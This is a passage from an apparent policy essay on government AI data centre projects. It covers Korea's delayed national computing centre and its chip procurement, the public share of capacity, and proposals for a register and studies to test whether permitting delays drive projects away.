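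In another tender that year, the ministry bought some 13,000 AI chips for about 1.46 trillion won and looked for companies to house and run them. According to the OECD, the ministry spent a month on public bidding, proposal assessments and site inspections, and chose Naver, Kakao and another cloud company, NHN. Naver and Kakao had both stayed out of the computing centre a few months earlier. They accepted inspections when the state paid for the chips, which suggests that the financial risk had put them off.

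The failed rounds did delay the project. The ministry had planned to choose a partner by the end of August 2025, according to BizHankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid*, but signed about nine months late. About five months of the delay came between the first deadline and the third, and the rest came from a review that took seven months instead of the planned three. A ministry official had expected the building to be ready around November 2027, but it is now due in 2028. To make up some of the time, the operators plan to install part of the computing power in an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

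### Announcements, construction and public benefit

Speed helps most with winning an announcement, because a minister mainly needs a willing company and a date to make one. Loughton and Stargate UK both reached that stage.

A country also needs power, a customer and finance to win construction. Work has started on the Korean centre, but as of August its operator had only just applied for its electricity supply. More than half of Korea's recent grid upgrades have been late, and one major power line, originally due in 2019, is running eight years behind.

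Public benefit depends on the terms, and Korea got its builder partly by giving some of them up. Public institutions own 29% of the joint company and Samsung SDS owns 30%, as Kim (2026) explains in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*. The government has not published how many directors the public side appoints or how much computing time the centre must keep for universities and start-ups. With only one bid, it could not compare offers on either point. At the start of construction, officials told reporters that they had not settled the number or model of chips or the public share of capacity, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). Leaving the chip model open is sensible, but leaving the public share open is riskier, since the operator will have the strongest reason to refuse to reserve capacity when commercial demand is high.

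The chip purchase did better on this point. Kim reports that the government kept 10,456 of the 13,136 chips for public programmes and let the cloud companies use the rest. It paid for the equipment and set this split before anyone installed the chips, and the companies still bid. Researchers benefit only once they get time on the chips, so the ministry would need to publish how many hours each group has used and how long it waited.

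### Tracing the projects that leave

No public register tracks data centre projects from the first enquiry until their first chips are running, and even the number of projects is uncertain. Applicants for planning permission in Britain do not have to state that a building is a data centre, so Computer Weekly had to estimate the size of many sites from their floor area.

A useful register would give the dates when a developer secured the land, applied for permission, received each approval, got a grid offer, closed its financing, signed a customer and began operating. Researchers could then see how often a government check was the last thing holding up a project that was otherwise ready. The register would also have to include abandoned projects and where their developers built instead. Companies will not volunteer all of this, but a government that gives a project priority on the grid can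 require it.

New York's pause on environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more is a rare chance to test whether delay drives investment away. Researchers could compare projects just above and below the limit and follow the larger ones for a year or two. If most of the larger projects move to Pennsylvania or Ohio, delay does have that effect. If they wait, shrink to 49 MW or turn out never to have had a customer, the threat to leave is weaker than developers suggest. The pause stops permits altogether, so an ordinary three-month check should drive away fewer projects.

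Britain's DSIT could also compare the sites it chose as AI Growth Zones with those it rejected. If the rejected sites attract customers and start building almost as often as the chosen ones, the zones' faster treatment has made little difference. Because DSIT picked the better sites, it would have to compare chosen and rejected applicants that its officials had scored almost equally.
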